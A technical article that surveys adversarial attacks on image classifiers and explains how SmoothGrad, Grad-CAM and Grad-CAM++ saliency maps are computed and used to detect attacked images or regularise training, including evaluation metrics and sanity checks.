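# Saliency maps (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++) for detecting adversarial examples and for training robust models

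## Adversarial examples, saliency maps and the two uses made of them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of the picture influences a chosen output of the classifier. Researchers devised saliency maps to explain classifiers, and some later used them against adversarial examples in two ways. The first is detection, which involves computing the map of an incoming image and checking it for signs of tampering. The second is regularisation, which adds a term computed from the map to the training loss in the hope of making the classifier harder to fool.

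### Measuring an alteration

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

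They found an adversarial example close to the original for every sample they tried, on every network. These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

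Most later work fixes the maximum size of the change in advance. The attacker must find an $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$ and $f(x')\neq f(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a human annotator give $x$ and $x'$ the same label. This condition starts to matter when $\epsilon$ is large, because a large enough change can turn a 3 into an 8, and "8" is then the correct output.

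The size of a change depends on the norm, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Take a grey digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ of 784, an $L_2$ of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.1, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint haze and forbids the single dot, and an $L_0$ budget of 10 does the reverse. A defence tested under one norm may be worth little under another. (Units differ too: some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255, so that a budget of 16 there is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale.)

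*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can fool a network. If the score is $w^\top x$ and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the change that raises the score most is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With $n$ pixels and an average weight magnitude of $m$, this increase equals $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

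### The attacks that later results name

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies that move to a network in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

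The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the image back inside the budget after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called every image it produced "adversarial", even if the classifier still labelled it correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget, often with many restarts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

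The Carlini-Wagner attack goes back to looking for the smallest change that works. It minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c\,g(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change, $c$ is a weight and

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the score for $t$ must exceed all the others. The attack has a version for each of the three norms.

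The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels, each by a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. They pick the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's output while lowering the others, change that pair, and repeat. On MNIST, the attack produced the target class 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average.

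The "adversarial saliency map" in JSMA is an attack tool, although its name could suggest that it explains the label the classifier gave. It ranks pixels by how useful they would be for reaching a label the attacker chose. A detector tested "on JSMA" was tested against this attack and may not use saliency maps itself.

Adversarial patches need not be subtle. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one region of the image and optimised its contents over many images, positions, scales and rotations, so that a single printed sticker would work in any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was beside the banana. The natural limit on such an attack is the share of the image that the patch covers, rather than a pixel-wise budget.

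### What a saliency map is

*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) gives the general form of a saliency map as a function of an image, a model and an output class. Each image therefore has as many maps as the classifier has labels. A deployed detector does not have access to the true label, so it usually uses the map for the label that the classifier predicted.

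The plainest saliency map is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, also motivated with a linear model. If the score for class $c$ is $S_c(I)=w_c^\top I+b_c$, the magnitude of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear overall, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivative

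$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value. For a colour image, Simonyan et al. gave each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. A small change to a pixel with a high value can change the score a lot.

They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent the pixels do. Boxes drawn from the maps had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 object-localisation contest, though the network was trained without labels for object positions. The winning entry, which was trained on positions, had an error rate of 29.9%.

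The gradient map and FGSM use almost the same computation. FGSM keeps only the signs of the loss gradient, while the map keeps only the magnitudes of the gradient of a class score. Later saliency methods also use gradients. SmoothGrad averages the class-score gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

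### Two hypotheses

Detection rests on the idea that when a model misclassifies an image, its saliency map is also unusual. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, claim without qualification that a model that gives a wrong classification "shows wrong saliency as well". Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, make a similar claim about Grad-CAM, that the centre of the map lies on the main subject of a clean image but may lie elsewhere in an adversarial one.

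Saliency maps could plausibly reveal adversarial examples, but an attack may not visibly change the map. Gu and Tresp attacked a standard network with FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, and the maps before and after looked the same for every saliency method except the one they were proposing. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM often gives nearly identical maps for different labels on the same image. If the map barely depends on the label, an attack can change the label without changing the map much. A trained detector might still pick up differences that the eye misses, and Zhang and colleagues trained one on images and maps together. Adversarial patches seem easier to detect. Brown and colleagues describe theirs as "extremely salient to a neural network", so a map should highlight the patch.

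Classifiers also make mistakes on clean images, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean the image was attacked. If every wrong answer had an unusual saliency map, a detector would flag ordinary errors along with attacks, which its owner may or may not want.

The regularisation hypothesis is that a model is harder to fool if its saliency map is small, stable or well placed. Smallness has the best theoretical support. To a first approximation, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$, so a smaller gradient limits how much the attacker can raise it. In a linear two-class model, the attacker can shift the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the attack fails whenever the score is further than that from the decision boundary. Even in this model, robustness depends on the size of the gradient relative to the margin, not on its size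 alone, because halving all the weights and the bias halves the map without changing any answer or stopping any successful attack.

In deep networks the problem is worse, because a gradient can be tiny at the image and large a short distance away. For example, defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs, shrank the gradients that attackers relied on by a factor of $10^{30}$, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount. The success rate of the attacks then available fell from 95% to below 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner attacked the same kind of network through its raw scores and succeeded every time. This is called gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack.

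There is less reason to think that stable or well-placed saliency maps make a model robust. A linear model has a perfectly stable map, since the gradient of its score is the same for every image. Yet when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Stability may still help a deep network in combination with other things, but it can't be sufficient. Even if a map highlights only the dog in an image, an attacker can still change the dog's pixels.

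Conversely, there is good evidence that adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the current model, tends to produce cleaner saliency maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains this mathematically as the result of an implicit $L_1$ penalty in such training, which drives most values towards zero. This does not imply that making a model's maps cleaner will make the model robust.

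Evidence for one hypothesis is also not evidence for the other. In the linear model, every image labelled "7" has the same gradient map, clean or attacked, so a detector that uses only the map cannot distinguish them. The argument from gradient size, taken relative to the margin, still holds exactly. Conversely, a patch may stand out in an ordinary network's map without the network being any harder to fool. A test of detection compares one fixed model's maps on clean and adversarial images, while a test of regularisation compares two models, trained with and without the extra term, under the same attacks.

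### Who is attacking, and how to keep score

An unaware attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack also targets the detector, for instance by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attacker minimises. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) calls the two kinds of attacker zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, and places between them a limited-knowledge adversary who knows the type of detector but has to guess its details. The common label "white-box" usually describes access to the classifier, so a paper can accurately report white-box attacks by an adversary who knew nothing about the detector. Detectors that do well against unaware attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. A regularised model has no separate detector to evade, so an adaptive attack on it is one designed around the training term's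 effect on the gradients.

A detector sorts inputs into two piles, and four counts describe the result. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector flags, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake, here 5%. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every input detects every attack. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, if one image in a thousand is adversarial, a million images will produce 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

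The rate also depends on which images are counted in the top row. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. A study that counts every image an attack produced, as the terminology of Kurakin and colleagues would allow, measures something different, so the two rates aren't comparable.

Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an image counts as adversarial. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives a curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a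 detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The main measure for a regularised model is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when an attack may change each image within a stated limit. Ideally, an image would count as correct only if no permitted change could fool the model. Experimenters can only run the attacks they have, so the published figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 64% against attacks built without access to it and 46% against PGD with full access.

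## Computing SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps

SmoothGrad gives a value for every pixel, while Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce a coarse grid, often 14 by 14 cells or fewer. This difference in resolution largely determines which attacks each map could reveal.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that this happens because the derivative fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. To check, they moved one image in a straight line towards a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the derivative for a single pixel, as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image, changed sharply along the line. Since the derivative at one point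 is a poor guide to the derivatives at nearby points, a local average should be more informative.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a class $c$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$ to every pixel value of the image $x$.
3. Run the network forward on the noisy copy, then backward from the class score $S_c$ to the pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $n$ gradients, and average them.

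$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes. The map has the same resolution as the image, so a 224 by 224 colour image gives 150,528 values before the colour channels are merged.

The average has an exact meaning. Let $\tilde S_c(x)=\mathbb E[S_c(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the score of a second, smoothed model, which averages the original score over all possible noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

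$$\nabla\tilde S_c(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the condition for swapping the two operations, which is that the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the same identity by writing the smoothed model as a convolution with a Gaussian, and *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats the Gaussian as one smoothing kernel among many.

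A SmoothGrad map is therefore the gradient of a different model, up to sampling error. This matters for adversarial images because the attacker fooled $S_c$, not $\tilde S_c$. If the attacked image lies close to a decision boundary, noise may move many of the copies back across it, and the smoothed model may then assign a different label from the classifier's. The forward passes in step 3 already yield the labels of the noisy copies, so recording how often they match the original label requires no extra passes.

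Some implementations average the absolute values of the gradients, which breaks the identity. Suppose the score depends on one pixel as $S(x)=|x|$, and the input is $x=0$. Half the noisy copies have a slope of $+1$ and half have $-1$. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed curve at its lowest point. The average of the absolute values is 1, which measures how steep the score is nearby in either direction. Taking the absolute value after averaging is harmless because it gives the magnitude of the smoothed gradient.

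The order of averaging and taking absolute values also affects how much noise remains. Suppose a pixel's derivative is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The signed average of 50 samples has a standard deviation of about $0.14s$, which shrinks further as the number of samples $n$ grows, while the average of the absolute values converges to about $0.8s$.

Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues found the sign useful on MNIST, where digits are always white, but absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have derivatives of opposite sign, though both are evidence for "ball".

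They recommended a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. Later work has mostly used similar settings. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) used 10% noise and 100 samples, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 samples.

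These figures come from visual inspection, and a detector that compares maps numerically may need more samples. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same image give slightly different maps, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many passes. Using the same noise vectors for every image makes the maps repeatable but does not reduce this error.

The best noise level also varies between datasets. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) says that Smilkov and colleagues preferred about 70% on MNIST, and reports that on CIFAR-10 no noise level gave a sharp map for either of two networks. This is inconvenient because defences are often tested on CIFAR-10.

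Adding more noise in SmoothGrad makes the map more stable, but the map then describes a smoothed model that differs more from the original. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* includes a lemma that rewrites the smoothed gradient as $\mathbb E[\varepsilon\,S_c(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. So if the score stays between $-F$ and $F$, no entry of the map can exceed about $0.8F/\sigma$, a bound that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes the choice of $\sigma$ as a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

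Noise also pushes pixels outside the valid range. For example, a black pixel with value 0 becomes negative in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts the proportion as high as 12.62%. Clipping the copies brings them back into range, but the identity then holds only if the backward pass also goes through the clipping step.

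### Grad-CAM

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps or channels. Each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper of that name, weights these grids by their importance to a class and adds them up:

1. Run the image forward and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
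2. Run backward from the class score $y^c$, taken before the softmax, and stop at that layer. This gives a derivative for every position $(i,j)$ of every channel.
3. Average each channel's derivatives over its $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the weighted channels and set negative results to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

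$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of one backward pass. The map's grid has 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, an older network that many saliency papers use, and 7 by 7 for the more recent DenseNet.

A case with two channels of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to do by hand. Let the weights from step 3 be 0.5 and $-1$:

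$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now keep the activations and change the weights to 0.1 and 1.5:

$$0.1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+1.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The peak moves from the top left to the bottom right although the activations are the same. In a fixed network, the new weights must belong to a different class, because identical activations at this layer give identical scores and derivatives for any one class. So when an attack changes the predicted label, the map uses a different set of weights, and its peak can move even if the features have hardly changed. If the two classes have similar channel weights, the map hardly changes, which fits the finding in *CASE*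 that Grad-CAM often gives nearly the same map for different labels.

The ReLU in step 4 discards the $-2$, which is evidence against the class. Discarding such evidence helps locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left the ReLU out, the error rate of boxes drawn from the maps rose from 59.65% to 74.98% on ImageNet. But evidence against the predicted label might help detect adversarial examples, so the grid from before the ReLU is worth storing as well.

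Averaging the derivatives in step 3 can lose information, depending on the network. Some networks average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and feed the averages to a single linear layer. The derivative is then the same at every position of a channel, so averaging it loses nothing. VGG-16 has several more layers between the feature maps and the scores, and the derivatives vary by position. Suppose a channel has activations 4 and 2 in opposite corners, with derivatives $1$ and $-1$ there and zero elsewhere. The average derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM drops the channel. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies activations and derivatives position by position, gives 4 and $-2$. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide at the layer just before global average pooling.

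### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix a problem Grad-CAM has with images that contain several objects of one class. In the paper's example, three feature maps, each with 80 positions, respond to different objects or parts at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The activation and derivative are both 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest object appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, though each is equally good evidence for the class.

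Their remedy is to give each position its own coefficient and to count only positive derivatives:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)$$

In the example, setting each coefficient to one over the number of active positions makes all three weights equal to 1. To find coefficients for real networks, they assumed that the score is the weighted sum of the feature maps, $Y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k$. They inserted the formula for $w_k^c$ without its ReLU and differentiated twice with respect to $A_{ij}^k$, treating the coefficients as constants:

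$$\frac{\partial^2Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}=2\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\frac{\partial^2Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}+\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\Big(\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k\Big)\frac{\partial^3Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}$$

Solving this for $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$ leaves second and third derivatives, which are expensive in general. They avoided the expense by setting $Y^c=\exp(S^c)$, where $S^c$ is the raw score. If the layers above contain only linear and ReLU functions, the second derivative of $S^c$ is zero. Writing $g$ for the first derivative $\partial S^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$, the second and third derivatives of $Y^c$ are then $e^{S^c}g^2$ and $e^{S^c}g^3$. The exponentials cancel:

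$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}\qquad(g\neq0)$$

The coefficient is zero where $g=0$. Everything in the formula comes from one backward pass, and the remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

In the example that motivated Grad-CAM++, setting the derivative $g$ to 1 gives coefficients of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4 and weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The weights are far more even than Grad-CAM's, though not equal. But derivatives in real networks tend to be much smaller than 1.

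Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, measured the second term of the denominator in VGG-16. On one image it mostly lay between $-0.2$ and $0.15$, which puts the coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they found the same pattern over 10,000 images. With $g=0.01$, the largest object in the three-object example is again about seven times as bright as the smallest, so the correction almost vanishes.

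They also rejected the derivation. Its starting assumption supplies one equation per class for a very large number of unknowns, so it cannot determine the coefficients. The derivation then wrongly treats the coefficients, which depend on the activations, as constants. They compared this step to "solving" $\alpha x=x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha=2x$. The denominator can also come close to zero, and the most extreme coefficients they found were about $-1.4$ million and $560{,}000$.

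Grad-CAM++ still tends to score better than Grad-CAM, apparently because it uses only positive derivatives. Lerma and Lucas dimmed each image according to its map, ran the network on the result and compared the confidence left in the correct class. Over 4,219 images, Grad-CAM++ retained 1.24 times as much confidence as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM restricted to positive derivatives retained 1.16 times as much. When the maps were computed from probabilities, these ratios were nearly equal, at 1.27 and 1.25. In an ablation by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues on a set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on 61% of images, but on only 26% when it included negative derivatives.

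For most purposes, one can use Grad-CAM with only positive derivatives and avoid the unstable coefficients of Grad-CAM++. Unlike standard Grad-CAM, both methods mostly don't subtract channels that count against the class where they overlap channels that count for it. Their maps therefore cover more of the object, but maps for different classes may be harder to tell apart, which is a drawback for detection.

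Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are about equally fast. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, timed Grad-CAM at 52 milliseconds per map and Grad-CAM++ at 49. Score-CAM, which replaces gradients with a forward pass for every channel, took 1,160 milliseconds. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) averages the derivatives over noisy copies before applying the Grad-CAM++ formula, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies and does not make the grid any finer.

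### Which class, and which score

A detector has to work from the predicted label, and the choice of label matters. Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, while the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals correctly. The paper presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, which it may be for explanation, but a detector that examined the map for the true class would have found nothing wrong with this image. It would need to examine the map for "airliner", perhaps alongside the map for the runner-up label. Each extra class requires another backward pass, or $n$ passes with SmoothGrad. A training term can use the true label, because the training data include it.

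One must also choose between the raw score, or logit, and the softmax probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two derivatives are related. With logits $z_i$ and probabilities $y_i$,

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x}=y_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_i y_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

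With two classes, the right-hand side is $y_c(1-y_c)$ times the difference between the two logit derivatives. When the probability $y_c$ is 0.9999, that factor is about 0.0001, and if $y_c$ rounds to exactly 1, the factor is zero and the map is blank. Strong attacks often produce probabilities this close to 1, which is a good reason to use logits, as the original Grad-CAM does.

Logits also have a weakness: adding the same image-dependent quantity to every logit changes their derivatives but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a network by adding a term to every logit that depended on one corner of the last layer. This badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities. Piland and colleagues propose taking the derivative of the class's logit minus the mean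 of the other logits, which cancels any term common to all of them.

This weakness probably matters little for detection, where the defender controls the network and attackers can change only the image. It matters more for regularisation, because if the training loss penalises a logit map, the network could in principle reduce the penalty by learning to add the same term to every logit, which doesn't change any prediction.

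The evidence on whether logits or probabilities give better maps is mixed. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for both groups, while its results for plain gradients fluctuated.

Zhang and Zhu used a third option, the logarithm of the probability. Its derivative is the bracket above without the factor $y_c$, so it still works for a class whose probability an attack has pushed close to zero, such as "boxer" in the airliner image. The derivative still approaches zero when the class is almost certain. Grad-CAM gives the same map for the probability and its logarithm after rescaling. SmoothGrad gives different maps because $y_c$ varies between noisy copies, and using the probability gives more weight to the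 copies in which the class is likely.

### Layer, scaling and transformers

The last convolutional layer is the sensible default for Grad-CAM. The method works on any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects progressively worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. Maps from early blocks of a 200-layer network failed to locate the object. Early channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

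Most software then rescales each map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. This makes maps easy to view but removes their original magnitude. Two maps that differ only in magnitude, with peaks of 2 and 0.02, become identical. If an attack changes how strongly the score depends on the features, but not where those features are, rescaling hides the change. Raw values keep the magnitude but depend on the scale of the logits, so a threshold set for one network won't work for another. A detector can instead use the rescaled map together with its original maximum.

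SmoothGrad maps usually need a cap on their values as well, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the picture almost black. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives the top 500 or so pixels the same value, and an attack that changes only a few dozen pixels could lie entirely among them. Some methods also multiply the map by the image, which sharpens it but gives every pixel with value 0 a score of 0, erasing any trace of an attack in black areas. Both steps are better suited to displaying maps than to detecting attacks.

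Grad-CAM needs some adaptation for vision transformers because they have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and passes one vector per patch, called a token, through its layers. To apply Grad-CAM, one arranges the tokens in a grid according to their patches' positions in the image and treats each vector component as a channel. A 224 × 224 pixel image divided into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid.

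Many of these models compute the label from an extra token that has no position in the image, so the grid omits it. The other tokens don't affect the score after the last block of layers, so their derivatives there are zero. The maps must therefore use the tokens that enter the last block.

The sign of a derivative also means something different in a transformer. In a convolutional network, ReLU makes the activations zero or positive, so a negative derivative always counts against the class. Token components in a transformer can be negative, and a negative derivative times a negative component counts in favour of the class, so the Grad-CAM++ rule of dropping negative derivatives is no longer justified. Sarpong and Commey name two other methods as standard for transformers: attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, and a form of relevance propagation.

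### Matching the map to the attack

A diffuse perturbation changes almost every pixel by a small amount, so there is no distinct region to find. A gradient or SmoothGrad map has a value at every pixel and could show a change in fine detail, even one invisible to the eye. However, SmoothGrad removes small-scale fluctuations in the derivative that may help distinguish an attacked image. The plain gradient takes a single backward pass, so a detector designer can easily test both. Grad-CAM would react to such a perturbation only if the attack changed which broad region drives the label.

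Adversarial patches suit Grad-CAM much better. A square patch that covers 5% of a 224-pixel image is about 50 pixels wide, or roughly three cells across in a 14 by 14 grid. Grad-CAM is good at showing compact bright areas, and patch defences such as SentiNet and Jujutsu need such an area to decide which part of the image to edit. A small patch beside a large object activates few positions, so it runs into the footprint problem that motivated Grad-CAM++, although the strong activations that patches tend to produce should partly compensate.

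Grad-CAM is limited by its coarse grid. Each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image smooths the map without adding detail, so the map cannot locate the edge of a patch more precisely than the cells allow. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to outline objects, Grad-CAM missed bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin for the grid. A bright cell may also reflect pixels outside the square it covers, because each cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on a window 196 pixels wide.

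Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened their Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by maps from guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. The fine detail therefore comes from a method that fails a basic sanity check, because randomising the network's weights hardly changes its maps.

Grad-CAM maps are very coarse for small images. For 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images, the last convolutional layer of a typical residual network outputs a 4 by 4 grid, so the map has 16 values.

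## Checking whether a map reflects the model

A map can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps of some saliency methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines sharp transitions without using any model.

To be suitable for detection or regularisation, a saliency map should change when the model's behaviour changes and stay the same otherwise. Randomising the network's weights changes Grad-CAM maps, but the maps can also change when every prediction stays the same.

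### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the maps before and after. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output layer down, and in another they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest trained. In the label test, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The copy did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

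Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the label test. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the experimenters randomised, including in Inception v3, a large ImageNet network. On MNIST, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit after the network had learned from random labels. The study did not include Grad-CAM++.

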